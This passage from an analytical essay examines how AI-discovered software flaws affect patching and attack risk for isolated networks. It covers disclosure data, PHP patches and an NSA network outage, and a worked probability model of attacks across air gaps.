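Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

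Both can be true if disclosures rise while the number of exploited flaws stays the same. From January 2024 to March 2026, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, so 6.5 exploited flaws a month made up 1.9 percent. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to about 570 a month, the same 6.5 make up only 1.1 percent. Mosk calls this dilution and treats the fall in the share as suggestive, partly because only 13 firms had access. The result suggests that the added flaws were mostly ones attackers had not been using, and it gives no reason to think that attackers became less active.

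If the models are finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It hasn't so far, but a drop may take longer to show, since attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used that summer before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect within half a year.

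The figures rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms' products but not a smaller rise. Across all software, exploitation seems to have increased. Google's count of exploited flaws was running about two thirds higher by August than in 2025, though disclosures grew faster, and VulnCheck's figures showed no surge in zero-day attacks by June. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws increased roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers have more ready-made methods to choose from, even if they haven't used most of them yet.

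Attackers also did not have Mythos Preview during the study, so defenders can't count on the same results once attackers search for flaws with comparable models, such as the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Flaws still waiting for a fix

The surge of discoveries did not slow repairs of flaws reported by outsiders. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and notes when a patch comes out. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But repairs were already slow before the launch, when the Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of these flaws within 90 days.

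The records cover only flaws that the makers have fixed and disclosed, so they omit the backlog. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months, assuming nobody found more in the meantime. From June to September, the firms actually disclosed about 1,550 more a month than before the launch, a rate that would shorten the time to between six and seven months.

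An undisclosed flaw is safer than one with a public patch that nobody has installed, because attackers have no patch to study. The undisclosed flaw becomes dangerous if an attacker also finds it with a model. By then, the maker may have known about it for months while customers could do nothing. Makers therefore have good reason to first fix the flaws that other models are most likely to find.

Mosk could see when software makers released patches, but not whether customers installed them. The study therefore shows that new versions of widely used software became safer, but it can't show whether a power station or a ministry is any safer, since either may still be running an older version.

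### Why patches reach isolated systems late

An update can install itself overnight on a connected laptop, but at a waterworks with an air gap, someone has to learn that the patch exists, download it on another computer, check that it is genuine, and carry it to the control room.

The staff then need to test the patch, because changing the operating system might stop the pump software from starting. The waterworks can't safely test it on the only computer that runs the pumps, so it needs a spare system with the same equipment, which a small utility may not have. The supplier may also support the pump software only on versions of Windows it has tested. On a classified network, security officials may have to approve the changed system before anyone can use it again.

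Finally, many patches take effect only after a restart, and a plant, unlike an office, may have to wait until it stops its machines for maintenance. Suppose a patch comes out on 1 March, the supplier approves it on 20 March, and the waterworks finishes testing it on 10 April. If the yearly maintenance stop was on 1 April, the patch has to wait for the next one, 13 months after its release.

More frequent updates would shorten the wait for patches, but they would also bring more files into the isolated network. If each delivery has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing in malware, the annual risk is 0.1 percent with one delivery a year and about 1.2 percent with monthly deliveries. A one-way link into the network could deliver patches without USB sticks, but it would not help if an attacker had altered the patch at the supplier.

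A patching delay matters less while nobody can get an exploit to the system, so an owner can reasonably begin by patching the computers where an attack would have to start. These are the machines where staff load USB sticks, the engineers' laptops and any devices that check incoming files. They are usually easier to shut down for an update than a pump controller, and a patched laptop may keep malware from reaching an unpatched controller.

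### A flaw in PHP

In October 2026 the NSA had to consider this problem for a large part of the internet and for its own network. By some estimates, more than 60 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, found two flaws in PHP that let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. The developers planned to announce the flaws on Thursday 22 October, but details leaked on Tuesday and the patches came out on Wednesday, according to Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026).

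Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, reports that a working exploit was online before the patches, and CircleID's *PHP Releases Emergency Security Patches as Researchers Report Exploit Attempts* describes attempted attacks as the patches came out. But CISA had seen no successful exploitation by 26 October, according to gHale (2026) in *Call to Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*. CISA may have missed some, but the warnings and rapid patching may also have worked.

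The NSA (2026) issued its own advisory on the day the patches came out. It told organisations to list everything that relied on PHP, patch it immediately, and take offline anything they could not patch. It also said the flaws were serious enough to require immediate patching across the US government.

PHP needed a second round of patches in November. Another flaw had become public two days after the October patches, and its fix was still pending on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Later that day the developers patched seven critical flaws, one of them because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Anyone who had spent three weeks testing the October version then had to test the new one.

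### The outage on the NSA's classified network

By then the NSA was having trouble with its own patches. On Tuesday 17 November, NSANet, the internal network that staff use to exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently, and the disruption lasted three days. The agency told staff to arrive at headquarters in stages, and by evening had closed the site to most of them. The network was running again on Wednesday, but managers kept staggering arrivals because logging in put the most strain on it, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*.

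The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed PHP for the NSA's network outage. In a television interview on the first day, he said that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up" (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026). Several other sources gave the same explanation, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and did not name PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a common kind of maintenance.

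Microsoft products, airlines and banks had outages in the same week, which made many people suspect an attack. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation. Clayton told a House committee that the outages were separate and that nobody had found a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Outsiders can't check his account for a classified network, but PHP patches are a plausible cause, and the NSA had strong reasons to be installing them.

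If Clayton is right, the outage shows that NSANet runs some of the same public software as ordinary websites, so a flaw that an AI model finds in PHP can matter inside a classified network too. The outage came nearly four weeks after the NSA called for immediate patching. The agency may have taken that long to reach these systems, or it may have patched them in October and been making further changes. The developers released their next seven critical patches while the agency was still recovering. Matishak reports that it was unknown whether AI helped find the original flaw.

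The outage closed offices and made it harder to log in, but sources told Matishak that it did not harm intelligence work on the Middle East or support for the president's trip to Asia. A longer failure could have been much worse. At a power station, a patch that stops the controls from restarting might do as much harm as some attacks.

The owner of an isolated network therefore has to weigh the danger of patching too fast against the danger of waiting. Suppose a rushed patch has a 5 percent chance of causing a three-day outage, an average loss of 0.15 days, and two weeks of testing would prevent that outage. If an attack through the flaw would lose the owner 100 days of work, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an attack during those two weeks is below 0.15 percent. The chance could well be that low for an air-gapped network, because a stranger on the internet can't send a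 request to its web servers. Waiting two weeks would be reckless for a public website if an exploit were already in circulation.

AI could help attackers get better at crossing air gaps, which would make it riskier for the owner to spend two weeks testing a patch. But the owner may not need two weeks if AI models can test the patch overnight on a copy of the system.

### Isolate more and patch faster

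In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (22 June 2026), the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States warn that frontier models will transform attack and defence within months, not years. Their general advice to leaders is to isolate systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with equipment that its makers no longer support, limit who can use critical systems, and prepare for break-ins.

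Isolating systems makes them harder to patch quickly. The agencies partly acknowledge this by warning that delays are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles, but they set no deadline and do not explain how a plant that stops once a year could patch faster. For such a plant, it may be more realistic to strengthen the barriers around the old equipment and practise running it by hand.

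Some US agencies do face deadlines. On Tuesday 13 October, CISA gave federal civilian agencies until Friday to patch a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access product, according to *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited* (Greig, 2026). Attackers had been using zero-days in the product since at least 3 October. An agency that patched on the last permitted day could have been vulnerable for 13 days, 10 of them before CISA set the deadline. Even an agency that met the deadline would have had to check whether attackers had already got in.

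Short deadlines also put competing demands on the same staff. On the day CISA issued its order, Microsoft listed more than 1,400 flaws of its own. No large organisation can test that many changes individually in three days, and attackers will probably use very few of the flaws. Reserving the shortest deadlines for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as CISA did here, is a reasonable compromise, but the deadline then begins only after somebody has suffered an attack and noticed it.

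Britain's NCSC went further in December and told organisations to install patches within hours. That deadline makes sense for a public web server, given how fast models now build exploits, but on a classified network or in a control room it could cause more outages like NSANet's unless it left time for testing.

### The NSA's loss of access to Mythos

Finding flaws early depends on access to a good model, and some of the NSA's own defenders lost theirs in June. A government order on 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone, and some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose Mythos, according to Defense One. The agency's red teams, whose exercise was the basis for Senator Warner's claim about classified systems, lost it too, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. One source thought the NSA could still use earlier versions under older agreements.

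An order meant to keep a dangerous tool from foreigners thus took it away from people using it to secure American networks. It isn't clear how much harm this did. The large software makers disclosed far more flaws from June to September than in the two months before, so the order did not visibly slow their search. They may have kept using Mythos Preview or other models, or been publishing flaws they had already found. A red team on a classified network has fewer alternatives, because someone must approve and install each new model there.

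In August, the NSA sought access to all frontier models. That access would keep it from depending on one company, but a red team on a secret network would not automatically be able to use a model that officials had examined before its release.

Denying foreign firms access to AI models can also leave flaws in products used in other countries. Mosk compares Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, and warns that a country's software security may come to depend on its access to frontier models. The exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras. The first evidence that attackers are using one of these flaws typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products. A small water utility outside China that connects its pumps through a cheap Chinese router would also be at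 risk from flaws left in the router.

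## Whether isolation makes AI-found flaws harmless

Isolating a network makes its flaws much harder to exploit, but those flaws still become more dangerous as attackers get better AI models. In the invented example below, AI raises an attacker's chance of success about 15-fold, whether or not the network is isolated. An attempt on the isolated network still has less than a 1 percent chance of success, compared with 31 percent for a connected one.

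### The sceptics' argument

Written out in full, the critics' reply to Senator Warner has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To use a flaw on an isolated network, an attacker must first get onto that network.
2. AI does not get the attacker onto it.
3. Therefore AI adds little risk there.

Jake Williams, a security expert at IANS, gave the best-known version of this argument in late June, in response to the headlines about Mythos. He called the attack surface of classified networks (the places where an attacker can try to get in) "ridiculously low", because "you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". That remark contains only the argument's first premise. Williams didn't say that AI adds no risk, and he was talking about classified networks, not waterworks or power stations.

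US intelligence agencies have reasoned similarly. The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019), a leaked page from the agencies' internal encyclopedia, lists three ways to attack an air-gapped system: breaking in physically, using a trusted insider (who may not know they are being used), or tampering with the supply chain. It rates the chance of success as low because more complex attacks are less likely to work. But it also notes that truly air-gapped systems were becoming rarer.

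The sceptics' view also fits a November 2026 breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said it had not affected classified systems. The separation between the unclassified and classified systems apparently held, but this is weak evidence unless the intruders tried to cross it.

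Someone can reject the story about Mythos without accepting the sceptics' conclusion. In *Chinese AI vs Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a Black Hills Information Security podcast episode, the hosts debunk the story and then discuss why classified systems can be surprisingly vulnerable.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A better drill doesn't help a burglar get past the guard at a bank's front door, but it makes a burglar who does get past more likely to open the safe. The conclusion would follow if nobody could ever get past the guard, or if every burglar already had a drill that good.

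### People and products that are already inside

A disloyal clerk doesn't need AI to get onto the ministry's isolated network, because the ministry has already given the clerk a login.

Sceptics can fairly object that disloyal employees existed before AI and often need no exploit. But an exploit helps a clerk who can't open the war plans much more than an administrator who can already open every file. AI therefore adds most to the danger from employees with few permissions, who usually outnumber administrators and may have passed fewer checks.

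Suppliers also have a way into an isolated network, since its owner installs their software. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* accepts that an air gap works as intended, but points out that it "governs the path" and not what people carry along it. Sonatype sells tools for checking software components, so it benefits if owners worry about this, but the point is correct because the owner's staff would carry an altered update across the gap.

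Isolation can also make owners less careful about what happens inside. According to the infographic accompanying *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper for the security training organisation SANS, security controls often stop at the boundary and owners can't see much of what happens behind it. On a network like that, an intruder might need only an old flaw or a shared password, and AI would help the intruder less than it would on a well-defended network. Strong inner defences used to offset some of this danger, but owners can rely on them less now that two models have taken over AISI's well-secured range.

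### Turner's case for stricter isolation

Aaron Turner, a colleague of Williams at IANS, has worked on offensive cyber projects for the US government, according to IANS's profile *Aaron Turner*. He also thinks isolation works, but advises organisations with classified networks to consider dividing them further, "prioritizing extreme isolation of systems which may be difficult to update" as fast as AI may produce exploits.

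At the waterworks, this might mean putting the oldest pump controller on a part of the network that only one engineer's computer can contact. Malware on any other computer would then have to take over the engineer's before it could reach the controller. The controller would still have its old flaws, but fewer intruders would be able to use them.

IANS gives its clients similar advice and adds that experts should check whether an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw before anyone treats it as an emergency. That check matters more as AI models report more flaws. A waterworks that rushed to fix every reported flaw could use up its only maintenance shutdown on flaws no attacker could reach.

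Faster patching and stricter separation seem to work best together. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated an organisation with 260 linked systems in which flaws were found eight times as fast with AI. Doubling repair capacity while also weakening the links between systems by 60 percent limited the damage more than either measure alone. Faghani had to assume how quickly an intrusion spreads, and the simulated organisation was not air-gapped, so the result supports Turner's general approach but doesn't show how much risk that approach would remove for a ministry.

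### A worked example

The table gives new invented chances for the five steps, to use in the same formula as before.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Build an exploit | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reach the isolated network | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Take over what matters | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stay unnoticed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The chance of reaching the network stays the same, which concedes the sceptics' second premise. The chance of going unnoticed also stays the same, because Irregular's tests found almost no progress in that skill. The large increase in the first row has the best support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence that AI helps people find software flaws is particularly strong. In a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some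 they had not planted.

The whole attack then succeeds with these chances:

Without AI: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 percent

With AI: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5 = about 0.77 percent

AI raises the attacker's chance of success from one in 2,000 to about one in 130. If the network were connected to the internet, and the chance of reaching it were 0.8 instead of 0.02, the attack would succeed 2 percent of the time without AI and about 31 percent with it.

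AI raises the risk of a successful attack about 15-fold for both isolated and connected networks. It makes finding a flaw 4.75 times as likely, and building the exploit and taking over each 1.8 times as likely (4.75 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 15.4). The chance of reaching the network is the same with and without AI, so it doesn't affect this ratio. Isolation makes an attack 40 times less likely to succeed with or without AI, but it doesn't reduce the 15-fold increase.

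Whether AI adds "little risk" depends on how bad losing the network would be. For each attempt, AI adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk to the isolated network and 29 to the connected one. If losing either network would be equally bad, the sceptics are right that people should worry far more about the connected one. But owners tend to isolate the networks whose loss would do the most harm. If losing the isolated network would be about 40 times as bad, AI adds about the same expected harm to both.

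The sceptics have a better case when the attacker is a powerful spy agency, which may already have a stock of zero-days and people who can build exploits. If the agency's chances of finding a flaw and building an exploit are 0.9 each without AI, its attack on the isolated network already succeeds 0.4 percent of the time, and AI only about doubles that. Nearly all of the increase comes from taking over the network, where an air gap may prevent a model from helping because the attacker has no live connection. Without that help, AI would add almost nothing to the agency's chance of success. The 15-fold increase applies to a weaker group that had few exploits before, and such groups have rarely attacked air-gapped networks.

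Custom software also limits the increase. If the attacker can't get a copy of the program to study, AI may not help find a flaw or build an exploit. In the example, AI would then raise only the chance of taking over, and the risk would rise 1.8-fold instead of 15-fold.

### More attempts and faster patching

If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. For the isolated network, this chance is about 1 percent without AI and about 14 percent with it. For the connected network, AI raises the chance from 33 percent to almost 100 percent.

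With 20 attempts, AI makes a successful attack on the connected network only three times as likely, because the risk was already high and can't exceed 100 percent. The risk to the isolated network still rises 14-fold. But 20 attempts are much harder to make across an air gap, where each may require another USB stick or altered update.

Defenders can use AI too. Suppose they find and patch so many flaws first that the attacker's chance of finding a usable one is 30 percent instead of 95 percent. The risk to the isolated network then falls from 0.77 percent to about 0.24 percent. That is still almost five times the risk without AI, because AI still makes the attacker better at building exploits and taking over. To return the risk to 0.05 percent, defenders would have to cut the attacker's chance of finding a usable flaw to about 6 percent, well below the 20 percent it was before AI.

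Given the rise in disclosures that Mosk found, 0.3 might be realistic for a classified office network that staff update every month. It seems too optimistic for a control room that has to wait for a yearly maintenance stop to install updates.

In this example, for Turner's isolation to offset AI on its own, it would have to cut the chance of reaching the network from 2 percent to about 0.13 percent. If the defenders also patch first, the chance would have to fall only to about 0.4 percent. An owner who can't patch a system would therefore have to reduce access to it much more than an owner who can.

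### When one step affects another

In the calculation so far, AI does not change the chance of reaching the network. This assumption favours the sceptics, and there is some evidence against it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed calculation of this kind for nine types of attack. It splits each attack into steps, estimates each step's chance of success with and without AI, and also estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Nine security experts provided the estimates for one type of attack, and language models playing the part of experts provided the rest.

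Getting a first foothold in a network was one of the three steps, out of 14, that AI helped most, along with running malicious programs and causing the final damage. Murray and colleagues found this using AI systems from 2025, before Mythos Preview. A foothold can come from something as simple as a deceptive email, which wouldn't cross an air gap, so the result applies more directly to the contractor's office than to the ministry's isolated network. But an attacker who gets into the contractor's office more easily has more chances to infect a USB stick on its way to the ministry.

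If AI raises the chance of reaching the isolated network from 2 to 10 percent, the whole attack succeeds 3.8 percent of the time, 77 times as often as without AI. The chance of reaching the connected network can rise from 80 to at most 100 percent, which would make the whole attack 19 times as likely. So if the sceptics' second premise is wrong, AI increases the risk to isolated networks by a larger factor than the risk to connected ones, and the advantage of isolation shrinks from 40-fold to tenfold.

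Owners can also underestimate the chance that an attacker will reach their network if they consider only one route. An owner who carefully estimates the danger from USB sticks but forgets about suppliers will still underestimate the total risk.

How well a network is run can affect several steps of an attack at once. Suppose half of all isolated networks are well run, with a 0.2 percent chance that an attacker gets in and a 10 percent chance that the attacker stays unnoticed. For the other half, which are badly run, the chances are 3.8 percent and 90 percent. The averages are still 2 percent and 50 percent, as in the example. But an attacker with AI succeeds 0.015 percent of the time against a well-run network and 2.6 percent of the time against a badly run one. The average is 1.3 percent instead of 0.77 percent because carelessness at the border and carelessness inside tend to occur together.

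Dependence between steps can also help the defender. A model that tries many things quickly may be more likely to take over a network but also more likely to set off an alarm. If the chance of taking over rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the chance of staying unnoticed falls from 0.5 to 0.28, the chance of doing both stays at about 0.25.

### What nobody has measured

No one has published a measurement of how often attempts to reach isolated networks succeed. The known cases, such as Stuxnet and GoldenJackal, are mostly successes. Nobody knows how many infected USB sticks were never plugged in or how many human agents failed to enter a site. Without a count of failures, an estimated 2 percent chance of success per attempt is no better supported than 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

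This gap matters a great deal for the size of the risk but not for the 15-fold increase, which is the same at any fixed chance of reaching the network. The increase depends on how good attackers were at finding usable flaws before AI, which is also poorly known. If an attacker without AI had a 60 percent chance of finding one instead of 20 percent, the increase would be only about fivefold.

Any estimate of the chance of taking over an isolated network with AI is also a guess, because the models in AISI's ranges had a live connection. Irregular's evasion tasks don't measure how often staff in a real control room would notice AI-written malware.

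There is also no count of attempts. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each one tries, than about the chance that a step succeeds. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and that applies even more to the simple example here. They published the figures anyway so that experts could see where they disagreed. Williams and Turner could use the five steps in the same way if each wrote down the chance that an attacker reaches a classified network and how much AI changes that chance.

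Owners could measure part of that chance. An authorised team could try to get harmless marked files into an isolated network by the routes attackers use, and count how many arrive. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, about 150 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one file across. An owner who saw none arrive would have good reason to think the chance was below 2 percent, at least for the routes the team tried.
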